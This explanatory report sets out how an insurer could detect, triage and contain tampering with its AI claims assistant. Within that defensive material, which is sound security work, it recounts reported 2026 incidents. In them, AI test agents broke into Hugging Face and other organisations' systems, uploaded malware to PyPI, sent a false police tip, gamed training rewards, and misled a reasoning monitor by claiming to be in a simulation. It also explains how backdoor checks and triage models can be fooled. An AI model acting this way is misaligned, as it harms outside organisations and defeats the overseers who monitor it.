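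They also suggest looking for changes concentrated in a small part of the model, which should work better in this example because each of the backdoor's changes is a hundred times larger than a routine one. The figures are invented. An attacker who knew about the check could make smaller changes to more weights.

A claims manager needs about three minutes to read the whole system prompt, so an approval four seconds after she opens a complete rewrite of it is suspicious. An approval from someone on holiday is also suspicious, as is a request sent to a second administrator minutes after the first rejected it. Carelessness will explain most of the fast approvals, but the insurer would want to know about that too.

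The document index changes all day, so an alert on every write would be useless. Zhang and colleagues propose watching for sudden jumps in additions or removals, near-identical documents, and unapproved sources. They also mention a single document that keeps turning up in unrelated conversations. If one repair invoice appears in answers about theft, flooding and travel delays, somebody may have written it to match as many searches as possible.

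### Known attacks, unusual behaviour and decoys

Signature-based detection compares events with a list of patterns from known attacks, called signatures. (These are unrelated to the digital signatures on a model file.) A signature might be the hash of a known malicious program, or database code in a field that should hold a name. These alerts are usually accurate, and they come with an explanation because each pattern is listed with the attack it belongs to. However, this method can only detect attacks that somebody has seen before, which is why five malware scanners did not flag the malicious ONNX Runtime extension.

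Anomaly-based detection learns a pattern of normal activity and flags departures from it. Suppose an engineer's account makes an average of 40 requests a day to the registry, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread) of 10. A program set to alert at four standard deviations above the average would alert at 80 requests. This method works without a description of the attack, but it also flags an engineer who is working hard before a release. An intruder who keeps to 60 requests a day never triggers an alert, and if the program keeps updating its average, after a few months it will treat 60 as normal.

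Most of the rules in the table belong to neither type. "Only the release tool writes to model files" describes how the system should work, and any exception is worth an alert whether or not anybody has seen it before. The insurer can write rules like this because it has already decided who may change what. Such rules don't help with actions that many people may take for many reasons, such as looking up a claim, so for those the insurer has to rely on patterns and averages.

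A decoy is a file, account or password that has no legitimate use, so any use of it is suspicious. The insurer could put a folder called "claims-model-next-release" in the registry, create an administrator's account that belongs to nobody, and leave a false password in a configuration file. If the servers hold 200 passwords, ten of them false, an intruder who tries 20 at random has a 66% chance of using at least one false one. The insurer has to exclude its backup program and virus scanner from the alert, and tell as few people as possible which passwords are false.

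Zhang and colleagues describe a decoy for conversations. The operator plants an invented string in one customer's data, then checks whether it appears in answers to other customers. The insurer could create a claim for a policyholder who doesn't exist. If her name turns up in another customer's conversation, the assistant is mixing up its customers' records.

Decoys work best against an intruder who is searching. Someone who only wants to change the system prompt, and knows where it is, can go straight to it without encountering a decoy.

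### Limits on outbound data

An intruder who wants to steal the model has to transfer 140 GB out of the building. Limiting the speed of outbound traffic makes this slow enough to notice. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the environments that hold its own model weights, and its security systems can block a connection when unusual traffic suggests a theft. In 2025, it described this limit as one of more than 100 controls it uses to protect the weights, and as the one most specific to that purpose.

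The size of the weights gives the defender an advantage, because ordinary answers are tiny by comparison. The time a theft takes is the size of the file in bits divided by the speed of the line:

| Outbound limit | Time to copy 140 GB | Time if the thief first compresses it to 35 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 19 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 10 Mbit/s | 31 hours | 8 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 13 days | 3 days |

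The last column assumes that the thief stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which makes the model slightly worse but leaves it usable.

An outbound limit of 1 Mbit/s would be enough for the insurer. If each of its 6,000 daily conversations sends out 10 KB, the total is 60 MB a day, or less than 6 kbit/s on average. The insurer could also set an alert for any day on which more than 1 GB leaves. A thief using the full 1 Mbit/s would trigger it after a little over two hours, having copied 0.7% of the weights. Staying just below the threshold, at 0.9 GB a day, the thief would need 156 days to copy them all.

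Other data has to leave as well. The insurer keeps an encrypted copy of each release elsewhere, and at 1 Mbit/s that backup would take as long as a theft. The backup needs an exception to the limit, approved by two people, for one destination at an agreed time. Somebody also has to find every other flow of data before setting the limit, or the limit will disrupt them. Anthropic says that working out how data leaves its systems has improved its detection and response more generally.

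Anthropic called its limits "preliminary". It wanted them low enough that an attacker would struggle to take the weights before somebody noticed, even after breaking into much of the rest of its systems. It didn't publish the limits or report any test of them, so the case for this control rests mostly on the arithmetic. The arithmetic seems sound as far as it goes, but it doesn't account for a thief who physically removes a disk.

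A limit on outgoing traffic does little to protect a small adapter. The insurer's is 170 MB and would take 23 minutes to copy out at 1 Mbit/s, although it is of little use without the model it was trained for. A thief can also copy a model's behaviour by asking it questions and training another model on the answers. Zhang and colleagues give the example of putting about 50,000 questions to a legal-advice model. At 2 KB each, the answers would total 100 MB, which no limit on volume would catch if the thief spread the questions over a month. They suggest monitoring the questions instead, for instance for long runs in which each differs from the last by a word or two. For the insurer, 50,000 questions would exceed eight days of all its conversations, so a daily allowance for each account would at least slow the copying.

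None of this protects the insurer against alteration. An intruder who edits the system prompt sends in only a few kilobytes and takes no data out. Even an intruder who replaces the whole model sends data inwards, and one who trains a new adapter on the insurer's own machines barely uses the outside connection.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the insurer runs a detector over its million daily events, and ten of them are hostile. The detector catches 90% of hostile events and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. It will produce 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones. The chance that any given alert is real is

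(0.9 × 0.00001) / (0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.009

or about one in 112. Stefan Axelsson, a Swedish computer scientist, applied this argument to intrusion detection in 1999. The difficulty comes from the base rate, the share of all events that are hostile. When it is this low, even a tiny error rate on the harmless events produces far more alerts than the hostile events do.

Catching more of the hostile events hardly helps. With the false-alarm rate still at 0.1%, a detector that caught every hostile event would give 10 true alerts among 1,010. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.001% would help a great deal, leaving 9 true alerts and 10 false ones.

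The insurer may be able to use a stricter detector, because it doesn't need to catch every hostile event. The ten might all belong to one intrusion. If a stricter setting catches only 30% of hostile events, the chance that it catches at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. This is an optimistic estimate because it assumes that each event has an independent chance of detection. If the detector misses one event because it doesn't recognise the method, it will probably miss the others too.

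The insurer can also reduce false alarms by raising an alert only when two detectors flag the same event. Suppose each detector catches 90% of hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. If their errors are independent, together they catch 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of hostile events and wrongly flag 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, of the rest. The insurer would then get about eight true alerts and one false alert a day.

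But detectors' errors are rarely independent. An administrator at a conference in Singapore, for example, sets off both "login from an unfamiliar address" and "login at an unusual hour". If the second detector also flags 20% of the harmless events that the first one flags, there are 200 false alerts a day instead of one, and only about 4% of alerts are real. The unfamiliar address makes a better pair with "write to the registry without an approval in the release tool", because travelling doesn't cause unapproved writes. It also helps if the two signals come from different logs, because an intruder who disables a shared log stops both.

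The rules about model files produce few false alarms because they cover very few events. If approved repairs involve 12 direct writes to model files in a year and an intruder makes one, a rule that flags every direct write produces 13 alerts, and the insurer can investigate them all. The insurer should start with these narrow rules and add broad detectors only as fast as its staff can handle the extra alerts.

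### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for the public, detected an intruder by combining signals. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI agent system ran code on one of its data-processing machines, collected credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a blog post that summarises the company's later technical report, dates the agents' first recovered action to 9 July. The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on Monday 13 July, about two and a half days later.

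Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real signals from "the daily noise" in its security logs. It says that correlating those signals revealed the intrusion, but its disclosure doesn't identify the signals. On Thursday 16 July it wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday, or Sunday at the earliest. If so, the agents probably went unnoticed for one or two days, and staff then shut them out fairly quickly.

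The company's access controls also refused 84 operations on its stores of credentials and keys, an average of one every 43 minutes over 60 hours, but the agents still obtained one object containing 136 keys. An alert on each refusal might have exposed the agents much sooner, depending on when the first refusal came.

Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week. The change suggests that its weekend cover had been weaker, though the company doesn't say that an alert went unread that weekend.

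To reconstruct what the agents had done, Hugging Face ran its own AI agents over more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies those models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

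It advises others to test such a model and have it ready beforehand. The insurer already hosts a model, but it shouldn't investigate a break-in with a copy that the intruder may have altered. It would need a clean copy on a separate machine.

Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models or datasets, or with the software it ships. But according to its blog post, the agents had obtained write access to some systems, so they could perhaps have altered something. The finding depends on the logs, so Hugging Face could have missed tampering that they didn't cover.

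The intruder's speed may have made it easier to detect. It took about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or some 3,900 a day. If 3,900 of the insurer's million events were hostile, the detector described above would give about 3,500 true alerts and 1,000 false ones, so 78% of its alerts would be real. The comparison is rough because many of the actions took place outside Hugging Face's systems, and a single action can leave several log entries or none. Hugging Face, quoted by Forlini, stresses the drawback of "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret". The detector would also produce its 1,000 false alerts on each day before an intrusion, so the staff might have stopped reading alerts by the time the real ones came.

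Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own models, which it had been testing (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI (2026) confirms that Hugging Face's team had detected and stopped the activity and begun containing the damage before the two companies spoke.

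OpenAI says that its own security team also discovered the activity, but doesn't give a date. According to Reuters, cited by Forlini, the company realised that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face's disclosure, when staff began to see signs of it over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that a monitoring tool had already flagged suspicious activity by the company's agents on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the test didn't need to stop.

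### How long detection takes, and who notices first

Hugging Face's two and a half days is short compared with most of the other cases. Binance's attackers spent nine days in two developers' systems before taking any money, Anthropic missed its serving faults for weeks, and the interference at ByteDance allegedly went on for four months. Operations staff were faster in the case of the Chinese engineer, tracing his deletion command in just over 17 hours.

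These cases can't show how long intrusions last on average, because companies disclose only the intrusions that they or somebody else noticed. Alterations that nobody has found are missing from the record, and those are likely to be the ones that lasted longest.

Outsiders are often the first to notice a problem, as with Grok's February prompt edit and, apparently, OpenAI's agents. This is unsurprising when a model has been altered, because users see its answers while security staff see the logs.

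The insurer should therefore treat complaints as another source of alerts. Suppose an intruder's change to the system prompt affects 2% of conversations, or 120 a day, and one affected policyholder in 50 complains. The chance of at least one complaint on the first day is 1 − 0.98¹²⁰, or 91%. But a single complaint about a rejected claim looks like any other. Phone staff need to record what each complaint is about, so that three in a day about missing photographs raise an alert. Both they and outside researchers who find a flaw also need a way to reach the engineer on duty.

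Complaints reveal an alteration only when the person affected can tell that something is wrong. A policyholder who gets £1,250 instead of £1,450 may assume that the assistant calculated the amount correctly. If an alteration causes some claimants to be overpaid, hardly any of them will complain, and the insurer would have to find the alteration through its payment records.

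## Sorting alerts, escalating them and containing the damage

The insurer's detector produces about 1,009 alerts a day, nine of them real. At five minutes each, checking them all would take 84 hours a day, or 589 hours over a seven-day week. That is full-time work for 16 people, and only 15 engineers and administrators run the assistant. Organisations reduce this work through triage, an initial sorting of alerts into those to close, investigate or escalate.

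### Triage

Merging duplicate alerts saves the most time. An administrator who logs in while traveling abroad may set off 40 alerts in a morning, all with the same cause. Software can group alerts that share an account, machine or file and show them as one case. If 1,009 alerts become 200 cases, reading them takes 17 hours instead of 84.

The software can then add the context that a reader would otherwise have to look up, such as who owns the account, whether that person is on holiday, and whether the release tool has an approved change to the same file. If this shortens each case from five minutes to two, the total falls to just under seven hours, or about one person's working day, though some cases will still arrive overnight.

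Merging alerts removes some of the reader's chances to catch an intrusion. Suppose the nine real alerts belong to one intrusion, and she wrongly dismisses 30% of real alerts. If the software merges them, she makes one decision and has a 30% chance of getting it wrong. If she judged all nine separately and her errors were independent, the chance of her dismissing every one would be 0.3⁹, or about one in 51,000. The real chance would be much higher, because someone who dismisses one alert on the assumption that the administrator is travelling will dismiss the other eight for the same reason. Even so, separate alerts give her some second chances, so the software should reopen a closed case when a different kind of alert joins it. It should also give each case the severity of its worst alert, so that one write to a model file isn't overlooked among 39 odd logins.

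The reader next judges severity, which is how much harm the event would do if the alert is right, and confidence, which is how likely the alert is to be right. It helps to record them separately, because a single combined score might rank two alerts equally when one is much more urgent. An unexplained write to the weights may well be an unrecorded repair, but it would be very harmful if it weren't, so somebody should look into it within minutes. A claims manager's four-second approval certainly happened but probably did no harm, so it can wait until the next working day.

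The person reviewing an alert should write down why she closes a case. The reason should be specific enough for a colleague to check later, such as "administrator confirmed by phone that she is in Singapore" rather than "false positive". A case that needs investigation gets a named person and a deadline, and the software escalates it if the deadline passes. The reviewer escalates at once if harm may already be under way, or if the next step needs authority she doesn't have.

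### Errors by people and by AI models

Alert fatigue is the tendency to read alerts less carefully when most of them turn out to be false. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what looks like a similar problem, though in training rather than in a deployed system. By the spring of 2026, the company was producing training environments, the practice tasks on which a model learns, faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspect environments, and a person had to decide whether each flag was correct. Reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Anthropic doesn't say how often this happened or attribute it to fatigue, but one would expect such mistakes when reviewers have too many flags to check. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. OpenAI's on-call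 staff made a decision similar to the reviewers' when they let a test continue after a monitoring tool had flagged the company's agents. Two weeks later, those agents entered Hugging Face's production systems.

People also miss rare things even when they are trying hard to find them. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. About one in 112 of the insurer's alerts is real, so a 30% rate of wrong dismissals is plausible, although reading log entries is a different task from searching pictures. Only a detector with fewer false alarms would help, because merging alerts reduces the number of real cases along with the false ones.

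Another option is to have an AI model read the alerts first, as Hugging Face does. Some of the best public evidence on how well this works comes from Anthropic's search for tests in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test runs and found three incidents. According to its follow-up report in September, the search relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts and missed a set of them. A fourth incident turned up in August, when staff were assembling transcripts for an outside reviewer.

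Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, selected 9.2 million of them (1.9%), which Claude reviewed. One person spending five minutes on each would have needed more than 400 working years. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the method misses few incidents. A method that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like.

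It also tested whether several automated monitors would have caught the original three incidents. New monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. The filters that block dangerous autonomous actions in Anthropic's coding product would have stopped two of the three incidents. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning after it has acted missed the incident that worried Anthropic most, in which the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted its reasoning.

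An intruder could exploit the same weakness by attaching a misleading description to a change, such as "emergency repair, approved by phone", for the insurer's triage model to read. The model should therefore rely mainly on what the account did and on records that the account couldn't edit.

Suppose the triage model correctly closes 90% of the 1,000 false alerts and wrongly closes 5% of the nine real ones. About 109 alerts remain, and one in 13 of them is real. They take nine hours to read even without merging, so the queue is much more manageable for a tired reader. But the 5% isn't spread evenly, because a model that wrongly closes one alert from an intrusion will probably close the rest too, and a whole intrusion could be missed. The insurer can reasonably let the model merge cases, add context, rank them and close the trivial ones, while leaving every alert about a change to the live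 system to a person.

### Four levels of severity

The insurer sorts its cases into four levels, with level 1 the most serious. Acknowledging an alert means confirming in the paging software that one has seen it and is dealing with it.

| Level | Trigger | Who is told | Time to acknowledge | If nobody answers | Action already authorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confirmed intrusion, or harmful answers already reaching policyholders | Engineer and administrator on duty; head of claims | 5 minutes | A shutdown program takes the assistant offline, and the calls continue | Take the assistant offline; disconnect its servers |
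| 2 | An unexplained change to any live part or to the model registry; use of a decoy | Engineer and administrator on duty | 15 minutes | The case moves to level 1 | Revoke access; freeze releases; block payment proposals; roll back |
| 3 | Suspicious activity that has changed nothing, such as unusually large reads of model data | Engineer on duty | 1 hour | A second engineer is called; after another hour the case moves to level 2 | Revoke the account's access |
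| 4 | Probable carelessness, such as a very fast approval | The engineers' shared queue | Next working day | The case goes to the engineers' manager | None |

The time allowed for answering an alert depends on how fast the harm grows. With outbound traffic limited to 1 Mbit/s, a thief copying the weights would get 0.3% of them in an hour, so staff can take that long to answer an alert about a large read. A changed system prompt affects the next conversation. If nobody answers a level 2 alert within 20 minutes, the assistant goes offline. At its average rate, it handles about 83 conversations in that time, so a change that affects 2% of answers would reach one or two people. If the alert waited from 2:10 a.m. until staff arrived at 8:00, the change would reach about 29 people.

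The write to the registry at 2:10 a.m. would start at level 2, because the triage software finds no approved repair at that hour. The engineer on duty acknowledges it at 2:16 and moves the case to level 1 once the administrator says on the phone that she didn't make the change. If she is also the administrator on duty, the engineer has to call one of the other two administrators, because the owner of a suspect account should take no part in deciding what to do about it.

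Two-person control needs adjusting for incidents like this. Revoking access, freezing releases and blocking payments can't put anything new into service, so the insurer lets either person on duty do them alone. Rolling back the model or taking it offline requires both people, unless the second hasn't answered within five minutes. A dishonest engineer could abuse that exception to cause an outage, but policyholders would notice immediately and the log would record it under the engineer's name.

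The automatic shutdown needs its own small program because the monitoring program has only read permissions, and giving it power over the live system would make it a more attractive target. The shutdown program can only send callers to the telephone line.

### Why an unexplained change starts high

Most alerts can start at a low level and rise as evidence comes in. An unexplained change to a live model is an exception, because the evidence may take weeks to arrive. Test questions may miss a rare trigger, and an underpaid policyholder may never complain. If the engineer waits for signs of harm before raising the level, a change designed to look normal will stay at the bottom of the queue.

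Such an alert is also more likely than most to be real. Every legitimate change leaves an entry in the release tool, so software can rule out approved changes before it notifies anyone. The remaining alerts are for changes that somebody made outside the procedure, which need attention even if they were innocent.

Whether staff learn to ignore high-level alerts depends on how often they come. The insurer makes about 200 approved changes and 12 direct repairs a year. If 2% of them can't be matched to their approvals because of clerical slips, staff will get about four false level 2 alerts a year. Each one means some lost sleep and a phone call to lower its level. If the insurer gets 40 a year, it should fix its record-keeping and keep these alerts at level 2.

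### Containment by degrees

Containment means stopping an incident from spreading. It ranges from blocking one account to disconnecting the whole system. An organisation that has prepared only the drastic options will hesitate to use them.

Revoking the credential the intruder is using is the mildest step. The administrator also has to end the account's open sessions, because an intruder who has already logged in may not need the password again. This causes little disruption, since only one person has to stop work until she gets a new login. But it leaves any changes the intruder made in place, and it does nothing about other passwords the intruder may have collected. It also lets the intruder know that somebody has noticed.

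During a release freeze, the release tool blocks every deployment, whoever approved it. This stops an intruder with several stolen accounts from using the approved route, and keeps well-meaning colleagues from overwriting files that investigators need to compare. A two-day freeze would delay about one change if there are 50 a quarter. Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for roughly a month from April 2026 to overhaul the software behind them. The problem was faulty tasks, not an intruder, but the freeze gave the company time to inspect the environments properly. It flagged more than 10% of those in use and put them back only after fixing them.

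Blocking one function keeps the rest of the assistant running. If the insurer suspects that somebody has tampered with payments, it can stop the assistant from proposing them and have staff calculate them by hand. The insurer should set this block in the payment system, because adding "do not propose payments" to the system prompt works only if the model follows the instruction, and the model may be the part that somebody altered.

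Before rolling back, the administrator should revoke access and freeze new releases, because an intruder who still has a working login can make the change again. The administrator also needs to deal with the cause. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its model Claude Mythos Preview after noticing the model had begun to game its rewards. Anthropic resumed training from a checkpoint, a saved copy from before the model learned the behaviour, and changed the training tasks so the model wouldn't learn it again.

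Disconnecting the system cuts the servers off from the network. This stops an intruder who is working over that network, even if their route in is still unknown. It also stops the assistant from doing anything useful, so every caller is sent to the telephone line.

Some harm spreads faster than people can respond. The software that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded stayed in PyPI, the public library of Python packages, for roughly an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in that time. If those downloads came at an even rate, a person who responded in 15 minutes would have been too late for about four of them. Anthropic has since built a classifier that monitors its tests for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks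 the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The insurer could use the same order for its clearest signals. When somebody logs in with a decoy password, for example, software can end the session and then page the engineer.

Service can also return gradually. Anthropic restarted most of its paused training but kept some high-risk environments closed until staff could review them by hand. The insurer should decide beforehand what it requires before restoring the assistant: new credentials, matching hashes, closure of the intruder's route in, and normal results on the test questions. The assistant can then start with 5% of conversations, as with any other release.

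### Evidence, and a version known to be good

Restarting a server erases its memory, which may hold the only copy of an altered model or an intruder's program. The usual advice is therefore to preserve evidence before repairing anything. An engineer who sees policyholders receiving bad answers may reasonably object that protecting them should come first.

In practice, containing the damage seldom conflicts with preserving evidence, because a server can stop answering policyholders without being switched off. Suppose the insurer has four servers. The administrator diverts all policyholders to the telephone line, cuts the suspect servers off from the network and leaves the power on. She copies each server's memory first, because its contents can't be recovered later, and then its disk. At 2 GB a second, copying 140 GB of weights from memory takes only 70 seconds. She hashes each copy so that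 investigators can prove it hasn't been changed, and records who made it and when. She also suspends the automatic deletion of logs. If the insurer needs the assistant back quickly, it can keep one server as evidence and rebuild the other three. A company that rents its servers should check what its provider's snapshots contain, since many include only the disk.

The administrator then has to choose which version to restore. The last approved release is the natural candidate, unless the intruder already had access when it was approved. Suppose the logs show that the intruder first used the stolen account 11 days before the alert. Any release since that first use is suspect, so the administrator should take the last one from before it, check its hashes against the manifest in the vault, and run the test questions on it before it goes live.

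Investigators may get the date of the first break-in wrong. In July, Anthropic reported that the earliest of its incidents dated from April, but in August it found one from January. An organisation that had rolled back to a March version because of the July findings would have chosen one from after the first break-in. Anthropic's incidents didn't involve altered models, so it had no model to restore, but investigators of an altered model could easily make the same mistake.

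The older the version the insurer restores, the more faults it brings back that staff have since corrected, such as the wrong motor excess. For a small file such as the system prompt, it is better for a claims manager to read the whole current text and approve it again, whatever its history. Nobody can check weights by reading them, so the insurer needs to restore those from the encrypted copies it keeps of each release, and it needs to keep the copies for longer than an intruder is likely to go unnoticed.

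### When to shut the system down

Shutting down the assistant over a false alarm sends its 250 conversations an hour to the telephone line. If each call costs £6 more than a conversation with the assistant, a four-hour shutdown costs £6,000, not counting the people who give up waiting.

The break-even rule compares that price with the harm the shutdown would prevent. The insurer should act when

p × L > C

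where p is the probability of an intrusion, L is the loss that acting would avoid, and C is the cost of the outage. Dividing by L gives the probability at which acting starts to pay, C / L.

Suppose somebody writes directly to a live server on a weekday morning. In a typical year, twelve of the thirteen direct writes are approved repairs and one is an intruder's, so before anyone checks for an approval, the probability p that this write is an intruder's is 1/13, or about 8%. An intruder could cost £60,000 over the next four hours: £50,000 in false payments that staff would approve because the assistant proposed them, and £10,000 to correct wrong answers and letters. Shutting down pays only if p is above 6,000 / 60,000, or 10%, so the engineer should leave the assistant running.

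She can still block payment proposals. That costs perhaps £1,000 in staff time and avoids the £50,000 loss, so it is worth doing at any probability above 2%, and she should do it at once. Shutting down the rest of the assistant would then cost another £5,000 and avoid only another £10,000 in losses, so it is worth doing only above 50%. Ten minutes later she has found no approval for the change, and the administrator whose account made it denies making it. She puts the probability at 90% and takes the assistant offline.

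These figures are invented, and real ones would be rough estimates. If L were £600,000, a shutdown would be worthwhile at 1%. The insurer should calculate this in advance and put the result in the last column of its severity table, so that nobody has to estimate it at 2 a.m.

L covers only the loss that acting can still prevent. Taking the assistant offline doesn't recover a model that a thief has already copied. The rule works badly for harm that is hard to put a price on. If the assistant is telling people to switch on the electricity in a flooded house, the insurer should take it offline on much weaker evidence than a calculation in pounds would require.

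A manager who applies the rule must also accept fairly frequent false alarms. At a threshold of 10%, as many as nine shutdowns in ten could be false alarms without the policy losing money. The manager may be tempted to blame the engineer after a few of them, but an engineer who has been blamed will wait for proof before shutting the system down again.

### Two Anthropic timelines from 2026

Anthropic has published enough dates from 2026 to show how time was spent during two incidents. Both concerned its evaluations and internal use of Claude, not an intruder altering a deployed model.

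The July case began with capture-the-flag tests, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told Claude it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misconfiguration at Irregular, an outside testing company. In three incidents, Claude broke into real organisations' systems. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and two days later Anthropic began to review its own tests.

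The October case is much smaller. According to The Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where the model filled in a form suggesting that it might have information about a case. The dates below come from the police, relaying Anthropic's account, as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

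| | Break-ins reported in July | False police tip |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest event | April | 18 July |
| Discovery | 23–24 July | 28 September |
| Containment | All cybersecurity evaluations stopped on 23 July | Testing process shut down after discovery |
| Notice to those affected | 27 July | 7 October |
| From event to discovery | 12 to 16 weeks | 72 days |
| From discovery to notice | 3 days | 9 days |

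In July, Anthropic stopped the evaluations as soon as it saw transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, a day before it had identified all three incidents. The break-even rule would support stopping then, since pausing tests inconveniences researchers but not customers. Anthropic began notifying Irregular and the three organisations the following Monday, but by 30 July it had still not reached one of them.

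Most of the delay in both cases came before anybody at Anthropic knew about the problem. Acknowledging alerts faster would have made no difference, because there were none to acknowledge. Anthropic says that checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped to reveal the July problem sooner. The two organisations that were broken into hadn't noticed. The Philadelphia police, whose site's records had the tip marked as spam, didn't know about it until Anthropic told them.

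Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the October report, describes four categories of cases. One involves sensitive forms. In the other three, models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around a token or a fee to reach data, or used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. The company says the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and considers them significantly less severe than the break-ins.

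That judgement may partly explain why Anthropic didn't find the false tip until late September, more than two months after it began reviewing transcripts. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company first searched its transcripts for incidents as severe as the ones it had already reported, and looked for milder ones only after finding none. This order is sensible for triage, but it means that a case classed as mild can wait a long time, and the people it affects may consider it serious. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", and pointed out that unsolved cases involve grieving families.

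The search order can't explain the nine days between discovery and notice. The insurer could avoid a similar gap by setting a deadline for notifying outsiders that is separate from its repair schedule and applies at every severity level. A case that the engineers rate level 4 may matter a good deal to the one policyholder whose claim it concerns.

After the October cases, Anthropic also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, while leaving the rest of the testing running, until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

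### OpenAI's threshold for calling the police

A company must sometimes decide whether to escalate an alert to outside authorities. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the posts, and some urged senior management to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer the case to police, because it saw no "credible and imminent" planning. In February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

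The detector worked and people reviewed the alert, so the dispute is about where the threshold for referral should be. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that the company had since made its referral criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time before OpenAI will consider a referral, and the company would refer the same account today. Banning an account is also weak containment if its owner can open another. O'Leary disclosed that this user had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the user's name became public.

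In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the law professor Michael Geist (2026) opposes a lower threshold for reporting users to the police. He accepts that a referral would have been better in hindsight, but argues that low standards would expose innocent users to police investigations and encourage companies to watch private conversations more closely. He would judge OpenAI by whether it had a sound process and followed it, and would require companies to publish their escalation standards and yearly totals of their reports to the police.

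The numbers support his objection, because very few of the hundreds of millions of users are planning violence. A looser rule will therefore mostly add false referrals, just as a looser detector mostly adds false alerts. The break-even rule can't determine where to set the threshold for referrals. When the insurer shuts down its assistant by mistake, it bears much of the loss itself. A company that wrongly reports a user to the police loses almost nothing, but the user may be badly harmed, and a missed referral can lead to strangers' deaths. This is a reason for someone other than the company to help set the threshold, which both Geist and O'Leary say they would welcome in some form.

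The courts may now examine how OpenAI applied its own standard. British Columbia is suing the company in California for failing to warn the police, according to *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times UK, 2026). The province's privacy commissioner says OpenAI is also contesting an order to hand over documents about the case (*OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, The Canadian Press, 2026).

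## Assigning responsibility for escalation

The insurer's severity levels determine what the two people on duty may do in the first minutes of an incident. Someone also needs to be responsible for later decisions, such as when to return the assistant to service and whether to notify a regulator, and someone needs the authority to overrule a manager who wants the case closed.

### Six roles

The first responder is whoever answers the alert. At the insurer, this is the engineer on duty. The responder may raise a case's level without asking anyone and may take the containment steps that need only one person.

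An incident lead runs every case at level 2 or above. The insurer gives this job to the engineers' manager, who assigns tasks, keeps a timeline, and is the only person who may lower the level of a serious case. Until the manager answers the call, the engineer on duty both leads the response and makes the repairs. After that, the manager should leave the repairs to others, because a lead who is busy reading logs may not notice that nobody has called the head of claims.

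The model owner is responsible for what the assistant tells policyholders and decides when it goes back into service. The insurer chose the head of claims for this role because the hard part of the decision is usually an insurance question, such as whether the assistant is useful after a storm if it can't propose payments.

The security head is responsible for computer security across the company. She decides when the intruder has been removed, which passwords to replace outside the claims system, and whether to hire forensic investigators. The legal officer decides whether a law or contract requires the insurer to notify anyone, and sends any required notice. The chief operating officer, who is the executive in this scheme, makes decisions that affect several departments, such as shutting down the company's payment system or making a public statement.

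Junior staff can stop the assistant, but only senior staff can restart it, because a restart can wait for approval. If the engineer on duty needed permission to stop it from the incident lead, the head of claims and the chief operating officer in turn, and each took 15 minutes to reach, the assistant would handle another 188 conversations during the 45-minute delay.

### One owner and one deputy

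One person makes each decision and has to explain it afterwards, because two joint owners might each leave it to the other, as with change requests. This also applies under two-person control. The engineer is accountable for whether they propose taking the assistant offline, even though the administrator can refuse.

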